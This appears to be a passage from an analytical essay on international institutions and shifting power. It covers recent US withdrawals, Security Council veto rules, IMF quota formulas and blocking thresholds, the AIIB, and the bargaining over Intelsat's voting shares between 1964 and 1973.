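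*The UN Isn't Declining. It's Decomposing* (Patrick and Zaritsky 2026) reports that the Security Council passed fewer resolutions in 2025 than in any year for thirty-five years, partly because of four vetoes, two of them American. In 2023 the United States had voted to let the African Union lead its own missions with UN money, but in 2025 it blocked adequate funding for one in Somalia and made political benchmarks a condition of renewing the UN mission in South Sudan. Patrick and Zaritsky argue that supporting some functions while letting others wither is pulling the UN apart. Their paper is a useful correction to the counts of withdrawals, which would include none of these actions.

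The administration also built its own institutions. The Security Council authorized the Board of Peace in November 2025 to oversee a transition in Gaza, but the Board's American-drafted charter gives it a much wider role in areas of conflict. Trump chairs it in a personal capacity and can stay on after he leaves office. A permanent seat costs at least $1 billion, and only the United States has a veto. Romero and Patrick report that the Board had 27 members by April 2026, but that few Western allies had joined. This design is nearly the opposite of strategic restraint, because members are expected to commit themselves to a body that does little to limit its leader.

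Yet the United States stayed in the institutions that arguably matter most to it, including NATO, the IMF, the World Bank and the UN agencies that deal with aviation, telecommunications and nuclear inspection. Its ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, told a Senate hearing that if the country had not invented the organization, "someone else would". Some institutions made concessions to keep American support. The World Bank dropped its ban on financing nuclear power, though it kept its target of devoting 35 per cent of its lending to climate projects.

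Withdrawals have continued on a smaller scale. ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026) reported another in late September. The United States did not seem ready to leave the UN entirely, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump Said at the UN Was Important* from the same month.

### How the two theories fared

Keohane's theory accounted fairly well for the behaviour of states other than the United States. Most members kept the organizations going. The G20, a group of large economies, agreed a summit declaration in 2025 despite an American boycott, and only Argentina refused to support it. Kahler observes that other countries responded to American tariffs by speeding up trade agreements with each other, whereas in the 1930s they had raised tariffs too. The United States also found that replacing a regime is expensive. Its health department proposed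 spending about $2 billion on a substitute for the WHO's disease surveillance, and the substitute would still lack the information that Russia and China send to the WHO.

Keohane asked whether states would go on contributing to international institutions without a hegemon to lead them. Kahler thinks the danger used to be states that enjoyed the benefits of institutions without contributing, and is now governments that actively dismantle them. An institution that makes bargaining easier offers little protection against a powerful member that wants the bargaining to fail.

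Ikenberry's theory does worse. The leader broke the bargain, while weaker states mostly kept it. In the example, the leader tried to take 8 when the rules gave it 6. Breaking the bargain did have drawbacks for the United States. China pledged the WHO $500 million over five years, about forty times its previous yearly voluntary contribution, and will probably gain influence there as the United States loses it. That prospect did not stop the administration, even though Chinese influence was one of its complaints about the WHO.

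Ikenberry could fairly reply that the United States mostly left small bodies and stayed in large ones, as one would expect if institutions become harder to leave as they grow more valuable. But the United States also has the most control in the large ones, such as the IMF, so we cannot tell from this pattern whether it stayed out of habit or because of its voting power.

### Decline, domestic politics or confidence

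One explanation is that a declining state has turned against rules that no longer serve it. This fits the finding by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas that states losing relative power are more likely to withdraw, and the administration's complaints that the United States pays too much and that China has too much influence. It accounts less well for which bodies the administration chose to leave. China's rise hardly explains the decision to leave the International Cotton Advisory Committee, and a government that feared being overtaken would usually want to keep its seats.

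Timing is a bigger problem for this explanation. Relative power changes slowly, but American policy reversed in 2017, 2021 and 2025, each time with a new president. Kahler argues that domestic politics matters more than the number of great powers. He points to nationalist programmes, leaders who concentrate power in themselves, and loyal advisers who replace the officials who maintained international ties. His account also helps explain why many of the targets dealt with climate or gender, and why global finance largely escaped. The elites around nationalist leaders depend on open financial markets and have little wish to break the bodies that oversee them.

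Domestic politics does not explain everything, since some disputes have outlasted changes of president. Trump and Biden, for example, both blocked appointments to the WTO's appeal court. Decline may also work through domestic politics. Kahler cites the "China shock", the loss of manufacturing jobs to Chinese competition early in this century, and notes that the places it hit hardest became a base of support for leaders who attack established institutions. Voters there could have reacted to this consequence of decline without thinking about relative power.

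The administration may also have believed that the United States was strong enough to do without the rules, and sometimes it was right. In October 2025 it threatened to impose tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions on countries that supported binding limits on greenhouse gases from shipping. Several Caribbean states that had backed the plan months earlier then abstained or voted to postpone the decision. The administration has also preferred to negotiate trade deals with one country at a time, which lets it use its full bargaining power against each.

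A declining state might use its leverage in the same way while it still had some, but a government that planned for decline would try to turn that leverage into commitments that would still bind others when it was weaker. The Trump administration has done little of that. Its tariff commitments change often, and the Board of Peace is built around Trump himself. NATO members, except Spain, did agree to raise defence spending to 5 per cent of national income by 2035. That is a lasting concession, but Trump obtained it partly by casting doubt on the American guarantee that gives the alliance its value.

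Domestic change therefore best explains when the United States acted and which institutions it chose, and American strength explains why it thought it could bear the consequences. There is little evidence that it was deliberately responding to decline, but the available evidence covers less than two years of one administration.

The cause matters less to other governments than whether they can still rely on American commitments. Romero and Patrick describe allies that are already hedging, and countries that prepare for negotiations on the assumption that the United States may be absent or obstructive. Kahler predicts that the United States will never again be a reliable anchor for the international system. That may be too strong, since the country has twice rejoined UNESCO. But even if a future president rejoined everything the country had left, other governments would have to consider whether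 the commitment would outlast the next election.

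## Votes in the UN Security Council and the IMF

The United States has stayed in the IMF while leaving dozens of smaller bodies, perhaps partly because nobody can change the IMF's basic rules without American consent. Britain and France have similar protection in the UN Security Council. The Council's founders gave five named countries permanent seats and vetoes, which they keep even if they lose power. The IMF's founders instead gave members voting shares that could change with the world economy.

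Britain's share of IMF quotas, the subscriptions that largely determine votes, has fallen from about 15 per cent at the 1944 Bretton Woods conference to 4.23 per cent now. In the Security Council, it has the same veto as in 1945.

### Five permanent seats

The Council has fifteen members, and a resolution on anything but procedure needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members (the United States, China, France, Russia and Britain). Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment to these rules needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly, and then two-thirds of the UN's 193 members, or 129, must ratify it, including all five permanent members. Each permanent member can therefore block its own removal, the loss of its veto or the creation of a new seat.

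Britain and France have kept this guarantee despite losing their empires, but it has been less useful for getting what they want. In October 1956, after Israel invaded Egypt in collusion with them, they vetoed calls for an Israeli withdrawal. The Council then moved the matter to the General Assembly by a procedural vote, which they could not veto, and the Assembly called for a ceasefire. American financial pressure mattered more than the British veto, because Britain needed IMF money to defend the pound and the United States withheld its support until Britain agreed to withdraw its troops.

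Neither Britain nor France has cast a veto since December 1989, when both joined the United States in blocking a resolution that criticized the US invasion of Panama. They may avoid the veto because using it would draw attention to how they got it. France has proposed that the five permanent members voluntarily give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity. Both countries still draft many of the Council's resolutions, and other governments have to consult them.

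The Charter protects a country's permanent seat, but not necessarily the government that occupies it. After the Communist victory in 1949, the Nationalist government fled to Taiwan but kept China's seat for over two decades. In 1971 the General Assembly recognized the government in Beijing as China's only lawful representative. This decision did not amend the Charter, so the Nationalists could not veto it.

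### The expansion of the 1960s

UN members have enlarged the Council once. In December 1963 the General Assembly voted to raise the number of elected members, who serve two-year terms, from six to ten. Of the five permanent members, only China voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. All five nevertheless ratified the change by the end of August 1965.

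The UN had grown from 51 members to 113, mostly through decolonization, and the new states wanted more seats. Adding elected members left the five permanent members' vetoes intact, whereas a new permanent member with a veto could have blocked resolutions that any of the five wanted. After the change, the five did need the votes of four elected members instead of two to pass a resolution they all supported. They probably thought this a minor concession in return for good relations with dozens of new governments, whose support both sides in the Cold War wanted.

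By that measure, the case for expansion is slightly stronger now than it was in 1963, when there was one elected seat for every 18 countries without a permanent seat. Now there is one for nearly 19.

### What the excluded states do

States without a permanent seat can campaign for reform, compete for elected seats or act outside the Council. Voeten's model, in which a superpower gets more from the Council because it can act without it, explains why the last option works so unevenly. India or Brazil can discuss finance in the G20, but neither can credibly threaten to intervene alone in a distant war if the Council doesn't pass a resolution. The model also shows that if the other members are unsure whether the superpower would really act alone, bargaining can end in unilateral action that everyone would have preferred to avoid.

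India, Brazil, Germany and Japan, known as the G4, want permanent seats for themselves and better representation for Africa. They renewed their demand in September 2026, after 18 years of negotiations that Open Magazine's *18 Years of Talks, No Reform* (2026) describes as stalled. India has also rejected two compromises. In June it said that adding only elected seats, as in the 1960s, would border on failure, according to The New Indian Express' *India warns UNSC reform would border on 'failure'* (2026). In October it argued that permanent members without a veto would be second-class.

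Giving more states a veto would make it harder for the Security Council to pass resolutions. If each permanent member independently vetoed 5 per cent of drafts, about 77 per cent would avoid a veto with the current five members. That share would fall to about 57 per cent with eleven members, the total if the G4 and two African states joined on equal terms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* reports that critics already blame the veto for the Security Council's paralysis over Gaza, Iran and Ukraine.

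China has opposed any quick move to a negotiating text. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the General Assembly on 22 October 2026 that all five groups of issues in the talks must form a single package, and that governments should set no deadline before they reach consensus. *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (Global Times, 2026) reports that he also called for priority for Africa. A rising state can defend an old distribution of power if it already holds one of the best positions in it. China is the only Asian country with a veto, and it would lose that status if reform gave a veto to another.

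Even a large majority for the G4 would not guarantee reform. In *Can majority support alone bring about Security Council reform?*, Yokota (2026) warns against confusing political support, or even adoption by the Assembly, with the ratification that Article 108 requires. The reform of the 1960s suggests that permanent members may ratify a change they dislike, but it did not affect their veto power.

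### How the IMF distributes votes

Each IMF member pays in a quota, which also affects how much it can borrow. It gets one vote for every 100,000 units of its quota, measured in the Fund's unit of account, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. Basic votes make up about 5.5 per cent of the total and give small countries slightly more weight than their quotas alone would.

The Fund's governors must review quotas at least every five years. They use a formula agreed in 2008 as a guide:

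calculated share = (0.50Y + 0.30O + 0.15V + 0.05R)<sup>0.95</sup>, rescaled so that all members add up to 100 per cent.

Each letter is a country's share of a world total. Y is economic output, weighted 60 per cent at market exchange rates and 40 per cent adjusted for price differences. O is openness, or payments to and receipts from other countries. V is the variability of receipts and capital flows, and R is official reserves. A country with 10 per cent of world output, 6 per cent each of openness and variability, and 20 per cent of reserves scores 5 + 1.8 + 0.9 + 1 = 8.7 per cent before the last step. Raising the scores to the power of 0.95 then slightly increases smaller members' shares. A country that scores ten times as much as another gets a calculated share about 8.9 times as large.

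The formula does not bind the governors, and a member's quota cannot change without its consent. But a member's share of the votes can still fall as other quotas grow and new members join. The American share fell this way from about a third in 1946 to about 16.5 per cent now.

### The blocking share

Most IMF decisions, including those on ordinary loans, need only a majority of the votes cast, so other members can outvote the United States. Changes to quotas and to the Fund's founding Articles need 85 per cent of all votes. The other members together hold only 83.5 per cent, so they cannot pass these changes without the United States. They could if the threshold were 80 per cent. In general, a member can block a decision alone if its percentage share of the votes exceeds 100 minus the required percentage.

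| | American votes | Most the others can muster | Can America block at 80%? | Can America block at 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | About 33% | About 67% | Yes | Yes |
| 1969 | About 22% | About 78% | Yes | Yes |
| 1978 | Just under 20% | Just over 80% | No | Yes |
| Now | About 16.5% | About 83.5% | No | Yes |

The first increase in the thresholds was sought by the six countries of the European Economic Community and was not a response to a fall in the United States' share. The original Articles required 80 per cent of the votes for changes to quotas. An amendment that took effect in July 1969 raised this to 85 per cent for general reviews, and applied the same figure to allocations of the Fund's new reserve asset, the special drawing right. The United States could already block such decisions under the 80 per cent rule, but the Six together held only a little over 15 per cent and needed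 the higher threshold to do so.

The second increase fits the usual story better. In April 1978 another amendment raised the threshold for changing the Articles from 80 to 85 per cent. New quotas took effect at about the same time and brought the American share just below 20 per cent, so the United States would have lost its veto under the old threshold. In February 1989 the World Bank also raised its threshold for amendments to 85 per cent, as the United States accepted a smaller share there, partly to make room for Japan. The United States now has only a little over 15 per cent of the votes in the Bank's main lending arm.

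The United States thus gave up influence over ordinary decisions and kept its protection against the most important changes. This is a good exchange for a declining state if it acts in time. Raising the IMF's threshold in 1978 required 80 per cent of the votes, so the United States could not have done it alone, but it could still veto the alternatives. A state that waited until it had lost its blocking share would have had much less to offer other members for restoring it.

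A higher threshold also helps other groups to block decisions. The original five BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) together hold 14.8 per cent of quotas, just too little to block a change. Egypt, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, which have since joined the group, bring the total to about 17.5 per cent. That would be enough if they all voted together, but Iran and the Emirates, or China and India, may seldom agree.

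The founders of Intelsat, the satellite organization, capped the votes of its largest member. The IMF has no such cap, and no rule stops the American share from falling below 15 per cent. That would happen if the other members' votes grew by 12 per cent and America's stayed the same. The United States can prevent this only because changing quotas requires its consent.

### The reform that waited for Congress

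In 2010 IMF members agreed to double total quotas and move more than 6 per cent of quota shares to fast-growing and under-represented economies. China's share would rise from 4 to 6.4 per cent, making it the third-largest member. European countries lost quota share and agreed to give up two of their seats on the Executive Board, the 24-member body that runs the Fund's daily business. The American share of votes would fall from about 16.7 to 16.5 per cent.

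The Obama administration had helped to negotiate the package, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015. Most other members had accepted it long before, but they could not bring it into force without American votes. In return, Congress obtained the repeal of an exemption that had let the IMF lend very large sums to countries whose debts might not be sustainable, as it had to Greece. The reform took effect on 26 January 2016, and after a five-year wait it gave China a share in the IMF that was still less than half its share of the world economy.

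A veto can reassure the government that holds it, but the American veto is an odd safeguard because Congress used it to hold up a deal that the president wanted. Rising states learned that they might not be able to rely on an American signature until Congress had confirmed it, and several of them had good reason to look for alternatives in the meantime.

### An equal increase for everyone

The next two reviews left voting shares unchanged. The fifteenth ended without a quota increase. The sixteenth, in December 2023, raised every quota by 50 per cent, so each member kept the same share of the total. Andrea Shalal reported for Reuters that the decision largely followed an American-backed plan, and Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas* noted that many countries had wanted voting shares to change. Governors with 92.86 per cent of the votes still approved the increase.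 Borrowing countries presumably preferred more money for the Fund to no increase.

After approval by governors, the increase takes effect only once members with 85 per cent of quotas consent in writing, often after a vote in their legislatures. By the end of October 2024, members with 36.65 per cent had consented. A year later, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), 132 members with 72.78 per cent had done so, including China, Japan, Germany, Britain and France. The United States, which holds about 17.4 per cent of quotas, had not consented. Without it, the total cannot exceed about 82.6 per cent.

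The Bretton Woods Project (2026), a group that monitors the IMF and World Bank, reported in April that the United States had still not ratified the increase. In May the Executive Board extended the deadline by another six months, to 15 November 2026. An extension needs only a simple majority, so the United States cannot end the increase outright by vetoing one. Money probably explains little of the delay. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* points out that the US Treasury treats its quota as a reserve asset that earns interest, so raising it needs no large budget outlay, and that the increase would preserve the American veto. But the administration sees little urgency. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in October that the Fund had enough resources, while repeating American support for a quota-based IMF (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core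 Missions* (2026)).

The seventeenth review, due by the end of 2028, is harder to agree on. Members have agreed to work on a new formula because they disagree about whether the 2008 one is still adequate. By recent calculations, the 2008 formula would give China roughly twice its present share and the United States slightly less than 15 per cent, so applying it exactly would end the American veto.

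In April 2026, IMF members endorsed the Diriyah Guiding Principles, which say that quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, and that reviews should protect the poorest members and avoid "excessive change" in any member's share at one time (IMF, 2026). The principles do not define "excessive". If it meant more than one percentage point per review, doubling China's share would take seven reviews, or up to 35 years. Slow change reassures declining members but gives rising ones a reason to build their own institutions. In October, The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026) reported that the Fund was exploring a formula that could raise Ethiopia's share, while the G-24, a group of developing countries, wanted protection for small members.

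The IMF's rules require regular reviews, but a review does not guarantee change, and members have agreed on no shift in voting shares since 2010. The IMF's system is still more flexible than that of the Security Council, where India has waited for a permanent seat since 1945.

### Why some institutions adjust sooner

In *Explaining Institutional Change*, the political scientist Phillip Lipscy (2015) offers an explanation that depends less on voting rules than on what an institution does. He compares international institutions to firms. A firm with many competitors has to respond to its customers, while a monopoly can ignore them for longer. Similarly, an institution is slow to redistribute influence if its members have no alternative to it.

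Suppose membership is worth 4 to a rising state under the old voting shares and 7 under new ones. The established members would lose 3 by granting the new shares and 6 if the state left. If the state's best alternative to membership is worth 2, it will complain but stay, so the established members need not concede anything. If the alternative is worth 5, the state will leave unless it is offered the new shares, so the established members do better to grant them, even though the state's power inside the institution is the same as in the first case.

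The IMF and the World Bank are a good test of this theory because they are so similar. The same conference created both, they have nearly the same members, and both weight votes by economic size. But governments have more alternatives to the World Bank's work than to the IMF's. A government that wants to help poor countries develop can lend directly, use a regional bank or leave the job to private investors. Responding to a financial crisis requires large sums quickly and information about many countries at once. Governments also find it convenient to let an international body impose unpopular conditions on the borrower. Lipscy therefore expects the World Bank to adjust its voting shares sooner than the IMF, and he finds that it has.

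Japan, for example, became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984 but did not reach second place in the IMF, jointly with Germany, until the early 1990s. Japan could threaten to give less to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries and spend the money on its own aid programme, but it had no comparable substitute for the IMF. China's experience looks similar. In April 2010 the World Bank's shareholders agreed to make China the third-largest member. IMF members promised it the same rank some months later but did not carry out the change until 2016. Another capital increase at the Bank in 2018 raised China's shareholding from about 4.7 to 6 per cent, while the IMF's next increase left China's share unchanged.

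Two institutions are a small sample, and the difference between them is limited, since the United States has protected its veto in both. China's share of votes at the World Bank is also far below its share of world output, even though development finance is one of the more competitive fields. Competition seems to affect how quickly established members concede influence, but they have not yet given up the power to block further changes.

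### Threats, money and shame

Bernhard Zangl, Andreas Kruck and their colleagues pay more attention to how rising states bargain. They think institutional adaptation is possible, contrary to what pessimists claim, but harder than optimists suggest. In their account, it depends largely on whether a rising state can make a believable threat to undermine an institution. Having an alternative to the institution is not enough if using it would hurt the rising state more than the states it wants to pressure.

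They also describe ways to win concessions without leaving. A state can promise something valuable, as India did in 2008 when it accepted international inspections of civilian nuclear sites in return for de facto recognition as a nuclear power. It can shame defenders of the old rules, as Brazil did in 2001 when it condemned the United States for opposing easier access to patented medicines. Or it can try to persuade them that a change is right in principle. Shame probably works best against governments that say they believe in fair rules, and the present American administration often doesn't claim to.

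The IMF reform of 2010 fits this broader account quite well. After the financial crisis of 2008 the Fund needed money, and in 2009 China, Brazil, Russia and India agreed to provide about $80 billion while pressing for larger quotas. They had no rival to the IMF to join, but they had leverage because the IMF needed them, which an analysis of outside options alone could miss. That leverage faded with the crisis, and they then had to wait for the US Congress to approve the reform.

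Adaptation can disappoint weaker states as well. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* that the founders of the main postwar bodies wrote legal safeguards to balance strong and weak members. When power shifts, that balance may no longer suit either group. A small African state loses if China's larger share comes out of its own. The Diriyah principles therefore promise protection for the poorest members as well as room for the rising ones.

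### China's own bank

In October 2013, while the IMF reform still awaited approval by Congress, President Xi Jinping proposed an Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). The United States urged its allies to stay out. Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join, and Germany, France and Italy soon followed. The AIIB opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members and $100 billion in capital, ten days before the IMF reform took effect.

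Lipscy's theory predicts much of this. A newcomer can compete in lending for roads and power stations, and China had the money to do it. The World Bank then raised China's share in 2018. Established shareholders may have conceded this because the AIIB had shown that China could go elsewhere, but the Bank also wanted more capital, and China was an obvious country to ask.

China and its partners have had less success replacing the IMF. In 2014 the BRICS countries created a $100 billion fund to lend to one another in a crisis, but a member that wants to borrow more than 30 per cent of its allowance must also have an IMF programme. An older Asian arrangement has a similar requirement. Even states that resented the IMF did not want to lend large sums without its judgement of the borrower. This strongly supports Lipscy's distinction between the two fields.

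China's central bank has supplied emergency money to countries including Argentina and Pakistan through currency swaps, which need no new organization and no votes. These swaps could become a real substitute for IMF loans. If they did, the theory predicts that IMF members would offer China more votes. The United States could still veto the change, and the IMF would then lose business. Weisser and Kruck's *Power Shifts and Inter-Institutional Change in Global Finance* examines both the IMF's resilience and the possible openings for competing organizations.

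The timing in 2015 is another problem for a theory that treats each policy area separately. Supporters of the IMF reform in Washington cited the AIIB as evidence that delay was hurting the United States, and Congress approved the reform nine months after Britain joined the bank. The AIIB, a development bank, may have helped to change the IMF even though it could not replace the IMF as a crisis lender. Congress had other reasons to approve the reform, including the concession on large loans, so the AIIB's effect is hard to isolate.

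China wrote the AIIB's rules with its partners and received a blocking share of its own. The most important decisions need three-quarters of the votes, and China began with about 26 per cent. Chinese officials have said they would accept a smaller share as new members join. The bank now has more than a hundred members, and China still holds over a quarter of the votes.

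## Intelsat and the American majority, 1964 to 1973

The United States has kept its veto in the IMF for eighty years, but it gave up an even stronger position in Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, in less than nine. Intelsat owned and ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites. Under interim terms signed in August 1964, the United States held about three-fifths of the votes. In return, it promised to negotiate permanent terms, which everyone expected to favour it less. The permanent terms took effect in February 1973, limited every member to 40 per cent of the votes and ended the American veto.

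Members of Intelsat invested capital, paid for the circuits they used and earned a return. Each government held its own share or named a telephone company or postal ministry to hold it. The American shareholder was the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company that Congress created in 1962. Telephone and telegraph companies owned half of Comsat and the public owned the rest. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

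### Why Washington wanted partners

The United States could probably have built the system alone. *Coordination of a Separate Communications Satellite System Under the INTELSAT Agreements* (Hadar, 1991) cites official doubts, in a report of January 1961, that even the largest private company could afford it. But Comsat raised $200 million from investors in June 1964, which matched the interim agreement's estimate of the satellites' cost. Some senators wanted to keep the technology and lease circuits to other countries, and they held up the 1962 bill with a long filibuster.

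The case for including other countries was mainly political. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI, recounts that two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in orbit, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. Communications satellites were one field in which the United States led. A system that reached poor countries would spread American influence there, and sharing it with other countries would make it look less like an American monopoly. Hadar adds that a shared system might discourage the Soviet Union or Western Europe from building a competitor.

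The likely alternative was a system built by AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States. AT&T favoured satellites in medium orbits, which needed expensive ground stations and would mostly have carried traffic between rich countries. Washington preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler stations. Either system needed some foreign consent, because a satellite call requires a ground station at both ends.

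European governments first considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They bargained as a bloc for access to American inventions, a say in running the system and work for their own companies. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans wanted a second negotiation and the Americans wanted to delay it as long as they could.

Washington cared most about which type of satellite to build, and that decision would come early, while the United States still had most of the votes. The United States got the geostationary system it wanted, and because later influence mattered less to it, it could promise to give some of that influence up.

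### The interim terms

Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), each member had votes equal to its quota, the percentage of the costs that it paid. The negotiators set quotas by expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, which raised the American figure because of places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

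Ordinary business needed a simple majority, so the United States could win any such vote once enough other members attended to make a quorum. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, charges and large contracts, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, which in 1964 meant 73.5 votes out of 100. The other members held 39 votes between them, so they could not pass these decisions without the United States, which itself needed at least 12.5 of their votes.

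Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 votes. The United States had insisted on including them as a counterweight to Europe, but it still needed at least 4 European votes to reach the required 12.5. For some urgent decisions about the first satellites, the requirement fell to 8.5 after sixty days of deadlock. The United States and these three countries could then outvote all of Europe.

Comsat managed the system under the supervision of a committee that represented the larger members and groups of smaller ones. Any country could leave on three months' notice if it paid what it owed.

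### The 17 per cent ceiling

When new members joined, the founders' quotas all shrank in proportion, but the newcomers' quotas could not exceed 17 per cent in total. Each founder would therefore keep at least 83 per cent of its original quota.

Forethought reports that the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5. These figures are inconsistent, because reducing 60.1 by 17 per cent gives 49.9. The treaty's annex gives the American quota as 61.0, and with that figure the nineteen founders' quotas add up to exactly 100 rather than 99.1. The same reduction then gives a floor of 50.63 per cent, close to Forethought's figure. Forethought probably transposed two digits in the starting share.

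| | Votes in 1964 | Votes with newcomers at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Fifteen European members | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| New members | 0 | 17.0 |

The ceiling was almost as high as it could be without threatening the American majority. A ceiling of 18 per cent would have left the United States with 50.02 per cent of the votes, and a ceiling of 19 per cent would have left it with 49.41 per cent.

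New members also weakened the Europeans' position. In 1964 the Europeans could block an important decision by voting together, because the United States could find only 8.5 votes elsewhere. Once newcomers from other regions held about 4.4 per cent of the votes, it could in principle find the 12.5 it needed without any of the European founders. With newcomers at the ceiling, it could have drawn on about 24 non-European votes.

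### What the United States expected to lose

The interim committee had to report on permanent terms by 1 January 1969, and the United States then had three months to call a conference. The interim agreement obliged its members to seek permanent terms as soon as practicable and aimed to have them in force by 1 January 1970. But the agreement had no expiry date, so if the talks failed, the interim terms would continue and the United States would keep its majority.

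The United States nevertheless went into the talks expecting to give up its veto. In October 1967 it had proposed that no country hold more than half the votes and that important decisions require two-thirds. It expected to hold more than a third of the votes for at least three to five years, so the two-thirds rule would have let it block those decisions alone. European governments replied that not even the two or three largest members together should be able to block a decision or force one through.

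At the State Department, Doyle and Miller (1968) concluded in *INTELSAT Conference Issues* that a permanent American veto was "not obtainable". They argued that the United States should get something in return for giving it up, such as a promise that Comsat would stay on as manager for some years. They preferred a rule that no one or two members could veto a decision over a cut in American votes. They thought such a rule would do little harm because the United States could almost always find two allies on an important matter.

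The other large dispute was over separate satellite systems. France wanted to turn Intelsat into a loose federation of three regional systems and was working with Germany on a satellite called Symphonie. In *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968*, O'Malley and O'Connell (1968), who worked on telecommunications in the president's office, warned that regional systems could endanger the whole organization. They also feared that a looser Intelsat would help the Soviet Union attract partners to its planned rival, Intersputnik. A Soviet satellite above the Indian Ocean could serve India and Egypt as well as most of the Soviet population.

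The United States still had strong leverage because Europe could not yet launch such satellites. The *National Security Action Memoranda (NSAMs)*, a series of presidential directives, made American help with satellites and launches conditional on respect for the single global system. O'Connell wanted to keep refusing launches for systems outside Intelsat, even to Canada, because the French would immediately ask for the same.

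### The conferences of 1969 to 1971

The Intelsat talks took 27 months, according to Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation from the end of 1969 (COMSAT History Project, *Interview with Abbott Washburn*, 1985). The delegation's first chairman had thought one conference would be enough. The first conference, in February and March 1969, set up a committee to reduce the number of competing proposals. In 1970 Japan and Australia put together a compromise, which a working group turned into a draft. Delegates settled the remaining disputes in May 1971, and the agreement opened for signature that August.

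The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) tied each member's investment to its actual use of the satellites. Votes on the new Board of Governors followed investment, up to 40 per cent. Any excess went to the other governors in equal shares. If the United States accounted for 52 per cent of use and the board had 24 other governors, each of them would gain half a percentage point. That would hardly matter to Britain, but it would raise a governor with 1 per cent of the votes to 1.5 per cent.

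This system could adjust without a new bargain. IMF members have to agree on new quotas before voting shares can change, but in Intelsat a country that made more calls by satellite automatically got a larger share.

An important decision needed the support of either four or more governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their votes. With 40 per cent of the votes, the United States could block the first kind of majority alone, but it needed three allies to block the second. It also needed at least three allies to pass such a decision. This was almost exactly what the Europeans had asked for, which was that no three members should be able to impose or prevent a decision.

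The United States got what Doyle and Miller had suggested asking for. Comsat kept a contract to manage the satellites for six years after the agreement took effect, although Intelsat's own staff took over finance and some administration at once. A director general would then take charge of everything and contract out as much technical work as practicable. The headquarters stayed in Washington. The outcome closely fits Doyle and Miller's plan, but the agreement does not show that the Americans traded their veto for Comsat's contract.

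Members could also set up separate systems. A country planning one for international public traffic had to consult Intelsat, whose members would judge whether the system was technically compatible and whether it would do the organization "significant economic harm". The delegates argued for a long time over penalties for ignoring an unfavourable finding, but finally agreed that the findings would only be recommendations. They also exempted systems built solely for national security from the agreement.

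### Why the United States stayed

The United States lost fairly little by these concessions. Comsat's managers knew that other countries' use of the satellites would grow faster than America's, so Comsat's share would fall in any case. The American armed forces had their own satellite system. The United States gave up control over matters such as satellite contracts and charges, but it and three allies could still block a decision. Washburn thought, however, that Comsat's chairman at the time took the outcome almost as a personal defeat.

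The United States also had good commercial reasons to stay. It was the largest user, and the value of the network depended on stations in other countries. Comsat's *COMSAT at 15* reports that the price of a call from New York to London fell from $12 before the first Intelsat satellite to $5 or less later. About two-thirds of transoceanic communications then went by satellite. The rules on contracts favoured the best combination of quality, price and delivery time, which probably suited American manufacturers while they kept their technical lead. But these interests better explain why the United States wanted a worldwide system than why it accepted a smaller vote in one.

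Cold War aims help explain why the United States did not use the lack of an expiry date to keep its majority. Doing so would have supported the French argument that a single system meant an American one. Intelsat had 69 members when the talks began and 79 when they ended, and Washington wanted the goodwill of many of them. The American negotiators wrote that they wanted to avoid the impression of an exclusive club dominated by the United States.

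The effect of the partners' alternatives is harder to judge. Lipscy's theory predicts that members win concessions sooner when they can go elsewhere, and the Europeans had more prospect of doing so in 1971 than in 1964. But they still had no launcher of their own. Symphonie went up in 1974 on an American rocket, and the European Space Agency's Ariane was not ready until 1979. The United States therefore conceded before Europe had a full alternative, probably because refusing to compromise would have given Europe another reason to build rockets.

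The best explanation seems to be that the United States made its promise because of the Cold War and kept it because the concessions did little harm to its interests. The case shows that a leading state can plan for a smaller share and then accept it. But the United States gave way to allies and small countries, none of which could use a majority in Intelsat to threaten it.

### Competition and privatization

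The United States stayed in Intelsat after losing control, but later helped to weaken the organization. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to set up competing international satellite systems. Europe had fought for the right to build separate systems, and American companies could now use that right too. Washburn pointed out that the United States could go ahead even if Intelsat's members found serious economic harm, because the agreement contained no sanctions. He said this would be "thumbing its nose" at most other countries.

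The American government partly protected Intelsat by forbidding the new companies to connect to the public telephone network. Washburn thought that fibre-optic cables, which faced no such restriction, would be the greater threat. The first one crossed the Atlantic in 1988, and during the 1990s cable took most of Intelsat's ordinary telephone traffic between fixed points.

Intelsat also had to charge every user the same rate for the same type of service. When it cut prices to compete on busy routes between rich countries, it also had to cut them for poor countries, where it faced less competition. Rich members became less willing to support this, and after the Cold War the United States had less reason to court developing countries. In 1998 Intelsat moved five satellites to a separate company, and in 2001 its members privatized the rest.

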